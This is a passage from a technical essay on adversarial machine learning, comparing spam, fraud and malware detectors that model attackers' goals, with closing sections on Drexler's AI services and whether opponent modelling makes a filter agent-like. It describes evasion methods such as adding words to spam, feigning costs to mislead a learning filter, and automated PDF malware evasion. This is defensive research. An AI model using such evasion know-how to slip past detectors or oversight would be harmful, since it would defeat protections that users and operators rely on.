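Against a spammer who could add one word, the filter of Naveiro and colleagues was right about 91.9% of messages. It missed 17.7% of spam and blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. Naive Bayes had missed 19% and blocked about 6.8% before any attack. (The published table gives 68% for the last figure, but that is incompatible with the accuracy in the same row, so it is almost certainly a misprint.)

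They also tested a faster version of the filter on three collections, against a spammer who could add two words:

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 60.1% | 6.6% |
| Spambase | Risk analysis | 90.4% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Enron | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 100% | 28.3% |
| Enron | Risk analysis | 82.4% | 30.5% | 13.2% |
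| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Ling-Spam | Risk analysis | 95.8% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

On two of the collections, adding two words was enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. Its accuracy on Ling-Spam was still 80%, because most of the mail there is legitimate.

These are large improvements, but the learner in the main experiment had nearly perfect information about the spammer's payoffs. The simulated spammer gained 5 if a message was delivered, lost 5 if it was blocked, and lost 0.5 for each added word. The learner's distributions for the delivery gain and the blocking loss both had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its distribution for the word penalty ran from 0.4 to 0.6.

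The robustness test mentioned earlier, in which the filter stayed accurate when the spammer's beliefs differed from the learner's assumptions, is more informative. In a second version, Naveiro and colleagues changed the spammer's beliefs by random amounts that did not follow the type of distribution the learner had assumed, and accuracy stayed above 87%. But in both versions the spammer's beliefs were centred on the learner's assumption, so the spammer was equally likely to be more or less optimistic than expected. Neither version varied the spammer's payoffs. A learner that is consistently wrong in one direction, as in the example of the spammer who adds no words, might do much worse.

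Computation also limits this approach, because the filter has to simulate the attacker for every possible original of each incoming message. The number of originals grows quickly with the number of words a spammer may add. Sampling half of the originals typically halved the time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. Sampling a tenth lowered accuracy to 84.1%, and the filter missed 37% of spam.

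The method also needs an explicit probability for each message, which naive Bayes provides only by ignoring the connections between words. Most modern classifiers estimate the probability of a label directly and don't provide the probability of the message itself. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Gallego Alcalá (2021) tries to remove the computational obstacle by combining adversarial risk analysis with statistical methods designed for large models.

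### Games with a shared prior

The Bayesian game is an older way to handle unknown goals. Each player has a type, known only to itself, that determines its payoffs. A player's strategy specifies an action for each type it might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no type of either player can gain by changing its action, given the probabilities of the other player's types.

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to prediction games. The learner predicts a number rather than a label, and has a prior distribution over the parameters of the attacker's goal. If the prior puts all its probability on one goal, the game becomes an ordinary game with known payoffs. The players' goals conflict but need not be exact opposites. The paper gives conditions under which there is only one Bayesian equilibrium, which matters for the same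 reason as in the Nash prediction game. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same class of games.

Rios Insua and colleagues object that a Bayesian game still relies on common knowledge. The players need not know each other's payoffs, but they are assumed to share a prior over types, and each knows that the other uses it. A spammer who hides its costs is unlikely to agree with the provider about how probable each level of cost is. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the learner's own distributions, but it does not guarantee an equilibrium, so a spammer who works out how the filter makes decisions may have a better reply.

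The shared prior is less of a problem in the model of Roussillon and Loiseau, where the equilibrium strategy is also a worst-case defence and so protects the defender even if attackers have different beliefs. The defender faces one of m types of attacker and chooses a cap G_i on the average payoff of each type i. It then flags an input v with probability

π(v) = max over i of [U_i(v) − G_i] / [U_i(v) + D_i(v)], or 0 if that is negative

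where U_i(v) is what type i gains if v gets through and D_i(v) is what it loses if the defender catches it. This is the lowest probability that keeps every type at or below its cap, so it causes no unnecessary false alarms. However many inputs are possible, the defender has to find only m numbers.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 card payments, 0.172% of them fraudulent, and a single type of fraudster who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise. The probability of flagging a payment becomes 1 − G/amount, where G is the cap on the fraudster's expected gain. When the cost of false alarms is lowest, the bank flags €700 payments about 90% of the time, so G is about €70, and it would flag €100 payments about 30% of the time. When false alarms cost roughly twelve times as much, it flags €700 payments only about 10% of the time. The amounts of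 the legitimate payments are real, but the fraudster is modelled, so the example shows the form of the solution rather than how well it would work.

### Learning from reactions

Old mail contained very little information about the attacker's cost parameter in the Nash prediction game, but a learner can get better evidence by changing the filter it deploys and watching what happens.

If a spammer wants only a low score and its penalty for changing a message is the squared distance moved, its best response in the Stackelberg model is to lower each feature by that feature's weight divided by ρ_A, the weight on the penalty. If the provider raises a word's weight by 1 and the word's average feature value in spam then falls by 0.25, ρ_A must be 4. This estimate assumes that spammers have noticed the new filter and that nothing else about their mail has changed.

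Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, study a learner that starts with much less knowledge. In each round, the learner deploys a linear classifier, and one person alters her features to maximize her utility. The learner sees only the altered features and doesn't know her utility function. An adversary chooses who arrives in each round, and people's original features and utility functions may vary widely. For a broad family of manipulation costs, Dong and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier.

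They measure success by Stackelberg regret:

Σ loss(w_t, response to w_t) − min over w of Σ loss(w, response to w)

Here w_t is the classifier in round t. In the second sum, people respond to the alternative classifier, whereas ordinary regret would evaluate the alternative on the features that people sent in response to w_t.

The one-point example in which retraining settled at the capped weight of 10 shows why this matters. No permitted weight does better against the altered feature, so the learner's ordinary regret is zero from then on. But committing to a weight of 2 would have done much better, so with squared loss the learner's Stackelberg regret grows by almost 4 each round.

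The online method of Roussillon and Loiseau starts with more knowledge about the attackers. The defender knows the payoffs of each type but not how common each type is, nor what legitimate inputs look like. After each decision it learns whether the input was an attack and, if so, by which type. An attack by type i makes it lower the cap G_i, so it becomes stricter towards that type. A legitimate input that it might have flagged makes it raise a cap. The steps shrink as 1/√t, and after T rounds the Stackelberg regret is at most

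D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2) × L²

where D measures the range of possible caps, and L depends on how costly false alarms are relative to the stakes of an attack. If both are 1, the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 150, or 0.015 per round, and after a million rounds it is at most 0.0015 per round. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. A direct method that learns a separate flagging probability for each input has a bound that grows with that number, which makes it useless for data with many features.

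### Clues about who is attacking

The learner may also have some evidence about the attacker before it acts, such as the country a message comes from. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) analyses a leader that sees such evidence, called the context, in each round and then commits to a strategy, which may be random. The follower belongs to one of a finite number of types, and the leader knows how each type responds to any strategy. The leader does not know which rule links contexts to types, but it has a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. It learns the follower's type after each round.

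Suppose that three spammers each use a different tactic and work from a different country. The provider knows each spammer's tactic but not who works where, and it can check each campaign for only one tactic. A correct check is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. When the first campaign arrives, the provider can only guess among the three checks, so it loses 2/3 on average compared with a provider who knew the sender. It then learns who sent the campaign. When a campaign arrives from a second country, two spammers remain, so the average loss is 1/2. After that, the provider knows who works in each country and loses nothing more. The average total loss is therefore 7/6, however many campaigns follow.

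Balcan and colleagues generalize this calculation into a quantity they call the Stackelberg–Littlestone dimension. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee total regret below this dimension, even if it commits to random strategies, and they give an algorithm that achieves this bound. In each round, for every type that the surviving rules allow, the algorithm adds the immediate loss to the dimension of the rules that would remain. It then chooses the strategy that minimizes the largest of these totals.

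The older Littlestone dimension, which is 2 in the example, counts the mistakes an opponent can force on someone who tries to predict the type. It can be far too pessimistic. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which it is infinite, so the leader may never learn to predict the follower's type. The leader can still play perfectly from the start, because the same commitment is best against all the types that are hard to tell apart.

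If contexts come from a fixed distribution, the leader can instead learn from a batch of past examples, each with a context and a type. To keep its loss below γ on all but a fraction ε of new contexts, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most about

[d × log(e/ε) + log(2/δ)] / ε

examples, up to a constant factor. Here d measures the complexity of the candidate rules, counting only the differences that could cost the leader more than γ. Halving ε slightly more than doubles this number. The corresponding lower bound uses a different measure of complexity, which can be smaller than d, so the exact number of examples that the leader needs remains open.

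The three online methods differ mainly in what the learner has to know and see:

| | Known in advance | Seen after each round | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | General form of manipulation costs | Altered features | Shrinks relative to the number of rounds |
| Roussillon and Loiseau | Payoffs of each type | Input and attacker's type | Grows as √T |
| Balcan and colleagues | Responses of each type, candidate rules | Attacker's type | Bounded if the dimension is finite |

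Only the first of these learners works without a list of possible attackers. The other two also depend on feedback that a spam filter rarely gets. A user's spam report identifies a message as an attack but doesn't show what the spammer stood to gain from it.

### Misleading reactions and changing goals

All three methods also assume that the follower gives its best response to the current classifier, but an attacker who knows that the provider is learning may prefer to give a false impression of its goals.

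The provider in the opening example should install the strict filter if rewording costs the spammer 5, but the lenient one if it costs 3. A spammer whose cost is 5 can therefore pretend it is 3 by sending reworded messages against the strict filter, at a loss of 1 per campaign. If the provider is convinced after five campaigns and installs the lenient filter, the spammer earns 3 from each later campaign and recovers its losses after two. The provider loses 11 per campaign during the pretence and 10 afterwards. If the spammer had reacted honestly, it would have earned nothing and the provider would have lost 6 per campaign.

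A provider that waits for more evidence only delays this outcome. If the provider takes 100 campaigns to change its mind, the spammer comes out ahead as long as the lenient filter then stays in place for 34 campaigns.

The trick requires a patient attacker large enough to influence what the provider learns. One small spammer among thousands would bear all the losses from its pretence but share the benefit with everyone else. In the model of Dong and colleagues, a person who arrives only once has no reason to mislead the learner, because she would never face the classifier that her deception produced. So learning from reactions is probably safer with many small attackers than with a single determined one.

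When an attacker's goals change quickly, a learner can have low Stackelberg regret and still perform poorly. Low regret means that the learner did nearly as well as the best single classifier over the whole period, and that classifier may be poor. Suppose a filter can check for only one of two tactics, and spammers use the first from January through June and the second from July through December. Any fixed check misses half the spam. A learner that also misses half has no regret, although one that switched checks in July would have missed almost nothing.

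Shrinking steps make adaptation slower still. In the method of Roussillon and Loiseau, an attack in round 10,000 moves a cap by only 0.01. If a change in the mix of attackers requires a cap to fall by 0.5, the defender needs at least 50 more attacks to lower it that far. At the rate of fraud in the card data, that would take about 29,000 payments. Larger steps would let the defender react faster, but chance runs of attacks or legitimate payments would then keep moving its caps.

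Balcan and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their leader can use the context to recognize a new type of attacker at once. This works only if the relationship between contexts and types is stable. They cite a 2024 result by Harris and colleagues showing that if an adversary chooses both the contexts and the types without this restriction, the leader's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Its average loss then may not fall, no matter how long it observes its opponents.

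## When the best defence needs the attacker's goals

Learning an attacker's goals takes time, and the attacker may mislead the learner or change its goals in the meantime. The learner's losses depend on the messages that arrive, so strictly speaking it only needs to know which messages would arrive under each classifier it might deploy (the response map), not the attacker's goals.

### Same reactions, same defence

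Li and Vorobeychik write the learner's problem in a form that makes this explicit:

minimize over w [ Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), legitimate) + Σ ℓ(f_w(O(w, x_i)), spam) + penalty on large weights ]

The first sum runs over legitimate messages and the second over spam. O(w, x_i) is the message a spammer sends in place of x_i when the filter has weights w. The spammer's profits, costs and beliefs can affect the learner's loss only by changing O. If two spammers have the same O, each filter has the same loss against both, so the same filter is best against both.

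Very different goals can lead to the same map from filters to changes. In the two-word example, a spammer can add "agenda" and "minutes" at a cost of 1 each, so no disguise costs more than 2. All spammers who value delivery at more than 2 will therefore make the same changes against every filter, whether the value is 3 or 3 million and whether they want money or want to annoy people. Values between 1 and 2 give a second map, in which the spammer adds at most one word, and values below 1 give a third, in which the spammer adds none. The learner only has to know which of these three ranges the value falls in.

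Knowing the attacker's goal may also not be enough to predict the message, because an attacker who has to search by querying the filter may choose different words from one who has the same goal but knows the filter's weights.

Knowing the attacker's goals helps because a learner never observes how the attacker would respond to every possible classifier. Suppose the provider in the opening example has only ever used the lenient filter. It has seen spammers reword their messages, which they would do whether rewording cost them 5 or 3. Under the strict filter, a spammer with a cost of 5 would give up, while one with a cost of 3 would keep rewording. The provider therefore can't determine from old mail whether to switch to the strict filter, but it could if it knew the cost.

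The provider could also find out by trying the strict filter for one campaign. At worst it would lose 11 instead of 10, and if the spammer gave up it would save 4 on every campaign. With two filters to choose from, an experiment is a good substitute for knowing the spammer's goals. A filter with a thousand adjustable weights has too many settings to try, so the learner needs a rule for predicting reactions to settings it hasn't used. That rule could be a model of the attacker's costs and benefits or a statistical summary of past reactions, though the summary will probably become less reliable as the new filter differs more from the old ones.

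### The price of a wrong belief

In a zero-sum game, the learner can find its best defence from the feasible attacks and its own losses alone. Even when the game isn't zero-sum, that worst-case defence guarantees a limit on the learner's loss against any attacker limited to the feasible attacks, whatever its goals. In exchange, the learner forgoes whatever reduction in loss a correct belief about those goals would have allowed.

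In a variant of the earlier inspection example, a filter can again check each message for only one of two tactics, A or B, but the learner now loses 1 whenever the attacker uses the unchecked tactic, whether that is A or B. The worst-case defence checks for each tactic half the time and loses 1/2 on average, whatever the attacker does.

Now suppose the learner believes that the attacker only wants to use A, perhaps because B would ruin the attacker's message. If the learner always checks for A, it loses nothing when this belief is right and 1 when the attacker uses B instead. If the belief has probability q of being wrong, the learner expects to lose q, so acting on the belief is worthwhile if q is less than one half.

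A learner could also compromise by checking for A 80% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.2 if the belief is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. On average, this never beats the better of always checking for A and never checking for A, but it may suit a learner that can't tolerate an expected loss of 1.

Acting on the belief looks much better if the game repeats and the learner finds out when an attack gets through. Over 100 attacks, the worst-case defence loses 50 on average. Suppose the learner instead checks for A until the first B gets through, then switches to the worst-case defence. It loses nothing if the belief is right. If the belief is wrong, it expects to lose at most 50.5, with 1 from the first B and 49.5 from the other 99 attacks. An attacker cannot increase this loss by pretending at first to want only A, because each A does no damage while the filter is checking for A.

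The extra loss grows if the learner is slow to detect attacks using B. If 20 of them get through before it switches, its expected loss is 60. The strategy is also unsuitable where a single successful attack would be disastrous.

### Attackers who want a particular mistake

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured this trade-off for image-recognition neural networks. In ordinary adversarial training, the simulated attacker gains from any wrong label, but Ehrenberg et al. argue that real attackers usually want particular mistakes. For example, someone tampering with road signs to disrupt traffic would gain more from making a "stop" sign look like "yield" than from making "no left turn" look like "right turn only".

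The learner's problem becomes

minimize over f [ maximum over u in U of the average of ℓ(y, f(x + δ_u)) ]

Here u(y, y') is what the attacker gains when an image of class y receives the label y', and δ_u is the permitted change to the image that is best for this attacker. U is the set of goals the learner considers possible. If U contains every possible goal, the worst attacker is one who gains from any error, and the problem reduces to ordinary adversarial training. If U contains only the goal of an attacker who gains nothing from any label, it reduces to training on unaltered images. The learner can choose a set between these extremes when it knows only roughly what the attacker wants.

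The table gives results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. Each figure is the percentage of images labelled correctly. One kind of attacker wants mistakes within a category, such as labelling a dog as a cat, and the other wants mistakes across categories, such as labelling a dog as a truck. The network faces the worst-case attacker of each kind.

| Mistakes the training attacker wants | Unaltered images | Attacker wants mistakes within a category | Attacker wants mistakes across categories | Attacker wants any mistake |
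|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Any | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Within a category | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Across categories | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |

Training a network on the assumption that attackers want mistakes across categories raises its accuracy under attack by 6.0 percentage points over ordinary adversarial training if the assumption is right, but lowers it by 12.1 points if attackers want any mistake. When every image is attacked, the assumption improves accuracy on average only if it is wrong less than about a third of the time. But the network is also 5.3 points more accurate on unaltered images, so if attackers alter fewer than about 30% of images, its overall accuracy is higher even if the assumption is always wrong. Assuming that attackers want mistakes within a category raises accuracy under attack by 2.9 points if right,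 lowers it by 4.8 points if wrong, and slightly lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

A defender with more specific beliefs about the attacker's goals can gain more if they are right and lose more if they are wrong. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a network against an attacker with exactly one target label for each class. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the network did better against that attacker, by an average of 6 to 10 points, but worse against the most damaging attacker with different targets. Adding attackers with random targets to the training reduced this loss. The network kept some of its advantage against the expected attacker even when 80% of the training attacks came from others.

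Part of the gain may not come from knowing the attacker's goal. On a collection of road signs, the same type of network trained against mistakes within a category was right 61.7% of the time against an attacker who wanted any mistake, compared with 53.9% when trained against that attacker. Knowing the goal can't explain this difference, because the network that did better was trained for the wrong goal. The attack used in training is a likelier explanation. The goal-based attack raises the probability of the most promising target label, while the attack in ordinary adversarial training usually lowers the probability of the correct label, which is close to the flaw that Robey and colleagues identified.

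The results are also less relevant to spam filters, which have only two labels. A spam message can receive only one wrong label, so the filter can't benefit from knowing which one the spammer prefers. The only comparable thing to know is whether the attacker also wants legitimate mail blocked. Otherwise, spammers differ in how much they will give up to get a message delivered. These experiments don't vary that, because every attacker can make the same changes without penalty.

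### People who know the payoffs and still choose badly

The attackers in these tests pursued their goals with a search algorithm. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) studied human attackers instead, in 11,102 games played by 547 people. The games involved guarding places rather than classifying inputs, but they had the same order of moves as a Stackelberg prediction game. The defender committed to a probability of guarding each target. The player saw these probabilities and the rewards and penalties, then chose one target to attack. The basic version had eight targets and three guards, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport.

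The researchers compared three ways of choosing the probabilities:

- DOBSS assumes that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected value.
- MATCH, the method that Pita, John and colleagues proposed in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, doesn't predict the attacker's mistakes. It limits the damage they can do, so that a mistake that costs the attacker one point costs the defender at most one point too.
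- SU-BRQR uses a statistical model of how people choose.

In the statistical model, the probability that a player attacks target t is proportional to

exp(−9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty)

where the penalty is a negative number. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the three weights from the choices of 33 people. Raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points cuts the odds of an attack on that target, relative to any other, by about 63%. It would take about 2.7 extra points of reward to cancel this out. A player who calculated expected values would not simply add these quantities up, but the model fitted people's choices in 51 of 100 test games, while an earlier model based on expected value fitted 8.

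The table shows how often SU-BRQR did significantly better or worse for the defender than MATCH across 22 sets of payoffs.

| Players and game | SU-BRQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, re-estimated weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

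The experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They came closer to maximizing expected value than the online workers did, but SU-BRQR still did better than DOBSS against them for all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better for 19.

All three methods receive the attacker's exact payoffs, and even MATCH needs them to calculate how much the attacker loses by making a mistake. So these experiments can't establish whether it is worth learning an attacker's goals. They do support the argument about response maps, since DOBSS used the players' exact payoffs but an incorrect prediction of how they would react, and it performed badly.

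The study also does not show that every behaviour model beats a robust defence. In an earlier comparison by Pita and colleagues, MATCH beat a defence based on the expected-value model, which fitted poorly in this study. Nguyen and her co-authors also chose sets of payoffs for which the methods recommended clearly different defences, so the differences in performance are probably smaller in a typical game. When they tuned MATCH using their own behaviour model, SU-BRQR's lead over it fell to 5 wins against 3.

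### What malware has to keep

A learner can be wrong about the attacker's abilities as well as its goals and behaviour. Most models of evasion let the attacker change features directly, with a penalty for large changes, but a malware writer has to change an actual file without disabling its malicious function. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, examined how much this difference matters for detectors of malicious PDF files.

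They hardened each detector with a retraining loop like RAD, using two kinds of simulated attack. One changed the features directly. The other was EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files, then opens the modified files in an isolated environment to check that they still behave maliciously. For each detector, the table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML could not get past it. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure, and PDFRate examines its contents and details such as its size.

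| Detector | No hardening | Direct changes to features | Direct changes, essential features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |

For the two structural detectors, the usual simulated attack was a poor substitute for the real one. Tong and colleagues improved it by preventing the simulated attacker from changing "conserved features", which a real attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. One example is the part of the file that runs a script when someone opens it. SL2013 has 8 conserved features out of 6,087, and Hidost has 7 out of 961. Ordinary statistical feature selection found only 3 of SL2013's 8, because a feature can be essential to malware and also common in harmless files.

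Conserved features contain some information about what the attacker wants, because every attacker, however much they hope to earn, needs the malicious code to run. The learner uses this to narrow the set of feasible attacks without estimating the attacker's profit. Globerson and Roweis similarly used a limit on deletions to rule out empty spam messages.

This general knowledge held up better than a detailed model of one attack. The detectors hardened against EvadeML did very badly against MalGAN, a neural network that disguises malware by adding features, and in most cases caught none of the disguised malware. The detectors trained with the conserved features fixed caught all of it. Another attack was designed to hide the conserved features in a version of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is present. A detector that used only those features caught none of the malware, while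 the one that had used them to restrict its simulated attacker caught 98%.

The results come from one type of file, and structural detectors remained partly vulnerable to an attack that places malicious code inside harmless documents. Still, the results suggest that information about what every attacker has to preserve often helps a learner more than an exact model of how one attacker behaves.

### Does good control require a model?

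The claim that regulation requires making a model is famous in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued for it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If it were true in the ordinary sense of "model", every good defence would have to contain a model of what it defends against.

Conant and Ashby prove a much narrower result. Events s occur in a system with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds to each with an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event.

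To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to an event with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. Moving probability from one response to the other would make the outcome frequencies more unequal and so lower the entropy, which means the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one of them.

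The "model" is just the rule that assigns a response to each event. Any non-random spam filter has such a rule, even one that blocks every message. Richens and Everitt (2024) make the same criticism in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, citing Wentworth, and note that the rule could be trivial. If the possible outcomes are "right" and "wrong", the entropy measure also rates a filter that mislabels every message as highly as one that makes no mistakes, because their outcomes are equally predictable.

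The assumption of fixed probabilities is a bigger problem here. Conant and Ashby allow the probabilities to change slowly, in which case the regulator's rule must change with them, as a drift tracker's does. They don't consider a system that changes in response to the rule. With fixed inputs, a classifier never gains by randomizing. But the app store in the earlier example did better by flagging some apps at random than it could with any fixed rule, because malicious apps would have adapted to a fixed rule.

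Richens and Everitt consider an agent that must make good decisions after many different changes to its environment. The agent knows which change has occurred, but can't retrain. They prove that, in almost all such problems, anyone who knew the agent's best decision after each of a large family of changes could work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its performance. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

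The proof relies on finding the point at which the best decision switches. Suppose that 80% of the mail from a certain server is spam, and a filter has to give all of it the same label. Both errors are equally bad, so the filter chooses "spam". Now suppose a change makes each message legitimate with probability m, whatever it was before, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The best label switches when 0.8 × (1 − m) = 0.5, which is when m = 0.375. Someone who didn't know the original share of spam could calculate it from this switching point, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover a whole network of causes.

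Their theorem covers classification, but it doesn't show that a fixed classifier contains a model of its attacker. A fixed filter gives a message the same label however the world changes, so it can't make nearly optimal decisions after every change in the family. If all the mail that looked like spam became legitimate, the filter would still block it.

A learner that could choose the best filter for any change in spammers' costs, before seeing any of the new mail, would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. We could then expect to infer from its choices how those costs affect the mail. This fits the earlier argument that knowing the attacker's goals helps predict reactions the learner hasn't seen.

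Even then, the theorem would not strictly apply, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. That assumption is reasonable for labelling a single message, but not for choosing a filter that spammers will adapt to. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but don't prove it. The inspection example also shows that a defence can be optimal for the worst case without any information about which tactic the attacker prefers.

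### Automated attackers

Programs may fit the best-response assumption better than people do when there are few options and the payoffs are known. They can calculate expected values correctly, so a program would probably have played the airport game, which had eight options with known payoffs, as DOBSS assumes. Evading a classifier is harder because it usually means searching an enormous number of possible changes, and programs get stuck or stop before finding the best one.

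EvadeML keeps 48 variants of a malicious file in each generation and stops after at most 20 generations. Its failures against the hardened detectors made them look almost impossible to evade, but MalGAN then evaded most of them completely. MalGAN only adds features, and EvadeML can also add parts to a file, so EvadeML could probably have found at least some of these evasions. This is uncertain because Tong and colleagues didn't turn MalGAN's results into working files. More computing time wouldn't necessarily have helped, since running EvadeML for more generations made little difference against the hardened version of SL2013.

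An automated attacker may therefore be more consistent than a human one but still far from a best response. A learner that models one program closely may be unprepared for attacks that program misses. The language-model attacker that mostly repeated one tactic against an unchanging defender is harder to interpret, because it may have found the best tactic or just stopped searching once one worked.

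Automation probably has a clearer effect on costs. If software can reword a message without spoiling its meaning, the spammer loses very little by rewording, and manipulation costs estimated from older mail will be too high. In the two-word example, a spammer who values delivery at 0.5 adds neither word when each costs 1. If the cost per word falls to 0.1, that spammer will add both words whenever they are needed, as will every spammer who values delivery at more than 0.2. Differences in how much spammers value delivery then matter much less to the learner, and what a message must keep in order to sell anything matters more.

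## Whether opponent modelling makes a narrow service more of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, an approach to safe AI that relies on services staying narrow. It is an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single general agent with its own goals. He expects the same capabilities to come from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would develop new services. His standard example is machine translation. A translator takes in one text and returns another, and it has no goal beyond that text. Making it more intelligent would improve the translation without giving it any reason to do something else.

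A spam filter looks like a narrow service, since it takes in a message and returns a label. Unlike a translator, it has opponents. Drexler's proposal also needs services that have opponents, because he suggests that AI-based security services could keep dangerous AI agents in check, even agents far more capable than people. Such services would presumably have to anticipate what their opponents will do. If that made them agents, the proposal would rely on some agents to restrain others.

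Drexler does not regard knowledge of people as dangerous in itself. He points out that good translation requires knowledge of human motivations, just as it requires knowledge of sports and technical subjects. He also proposes models that predict which actions people would approve of. Developers could train these partly on cases from volunteers who try to "fool the AI", which is similar to the repeated retraining that makes spam filters harder to evade. In his view, such a model is not a rational agent, because it only makes predictions.

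His main reason for expecting services to stay narrow is efficiency. A developer who optimizes a system for one task, and accounts for the cost of computation, will remove abilities that the task doesn't need. This argument applies only partly to a spam filter. The developer has a reason to remove any ability to plan vehicle routes or prove theorems, but also a reason to keep a model of spammers, because it helps to catch spam.

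Drexler grants that there is no clear line between agents and non-agents, and that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. How much an opponent model makes a filter resemble an agent depends a good deal on where the model is.

### Four places for an opponent model

A model of the attacker can be in any of four places, or in several at once:

- **The designer's analysis.** A person works out what attackers want and can do, and builds the filter accordingly, for instance by merging words that spammers could swap into one feature.
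- **The training procedure.** A program computes or simulates the attacker's replies while it fits the filter.
- **The deployed weights.** The filter itself has learned to represent what senders are trying to do.
- **Reasoning at run time.** The system works out, for each input, what its sender probably wants or has done.

The table places three spam filters from the earlier sections, along with a language model that screens requests to a chatbot.

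| System | Where the opponent model is | What the deployed system computes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter of Dalvi and colleagues (2004) | Designer's analysis, run time | Which originals a spammer would have disguised as this message |
| Stackelberg filter of Brückner and Scheffer | Designer's analysis, training | A weighted sum of features |
| Retraining loop of Li and Vorobeychik | Training | Whatever the chosen type of classifier computes |
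| Language-model guard that infers a user's purpose | Weights, run time | The user's likely purpose, then a decision |

Of the three spam filters, the 2004 one is based on the simplest game, because its learner does not account for how spammers will respond to the new filter. It still uses its opponent model once deployed, because it must solve the spammer's problem again for each incoming message. The filter of Naveiro and colleagues does even more opponent modelling in use, because it simulates many different spammers.

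The Stackelberg filter comes from a more sophisticated game, but the learner uses the attacker's losses and costs only during training. The deployed filter is just a list of weights and a threshold. If ordinary logistic regression produced the same weights and threshold, the two filters would be identical, and it would make no sense to call one more of an agent than the other. Any agency that opponent modelling adds here must therefore be in the learner.

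It is harder to judge whether the retraining loop makes a classifier more of an agent when the classifier is a neural network. The simulated attacker is part of the training procedure, and the network receives only altered examples with their correct labels. The network might learn to represent attackers' aims if that helped it label the examples, or it might learn only which patterns are unreliable. Good performance under attack would not show which it had learned.

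A guard can infer people's purposes with a quite ordinary calculation, although doing so makes it sound much closer to an agent. Suppose a chatbot user asks for a list of words that make an email look legitimate to a spam filter. Of the people who ask this, 30% are spammers and 70% are administrators testing their own filters. This user has already described a company mail server, as 60% of the administrators and 10% of the spammers do. The probability that the user is a spammer is then 0.03/(0.03 + 0.42), or about 7%. The guard uses the inferred goal in the same way that naive Bayes uses a word, and allows the request.

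### Fitting the data and steering them

The learner that chooses a filter may do more than predict, and research on performative prediction offers a way to describe how much more it does. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data. For example, a navigation app may fill a quiet side road with cars by recommending it to everyone leaving a concert. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces this field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

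Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that follows when someone deploys model θ. For a spam filter, D is the response map in another form. Let Risk(θ, Q) be the expected loss of model θ on data from distribution Q. A model θ_S is stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about:

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ

A model θ_O is optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model faces the data that it would itself bring about:

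Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

In the opening example, the lenient filter is stable because its loss is 10 on the reworded mail it attracts, and the strict filter's loss on the same mail would be 11. The strict filter is optimal because its loss is only 6 on the plain messages it attracts, but it is not stable because the lenient filter would have no loss on those messages.

Replacing the stable filter with the optimal one changes the provider's loss by

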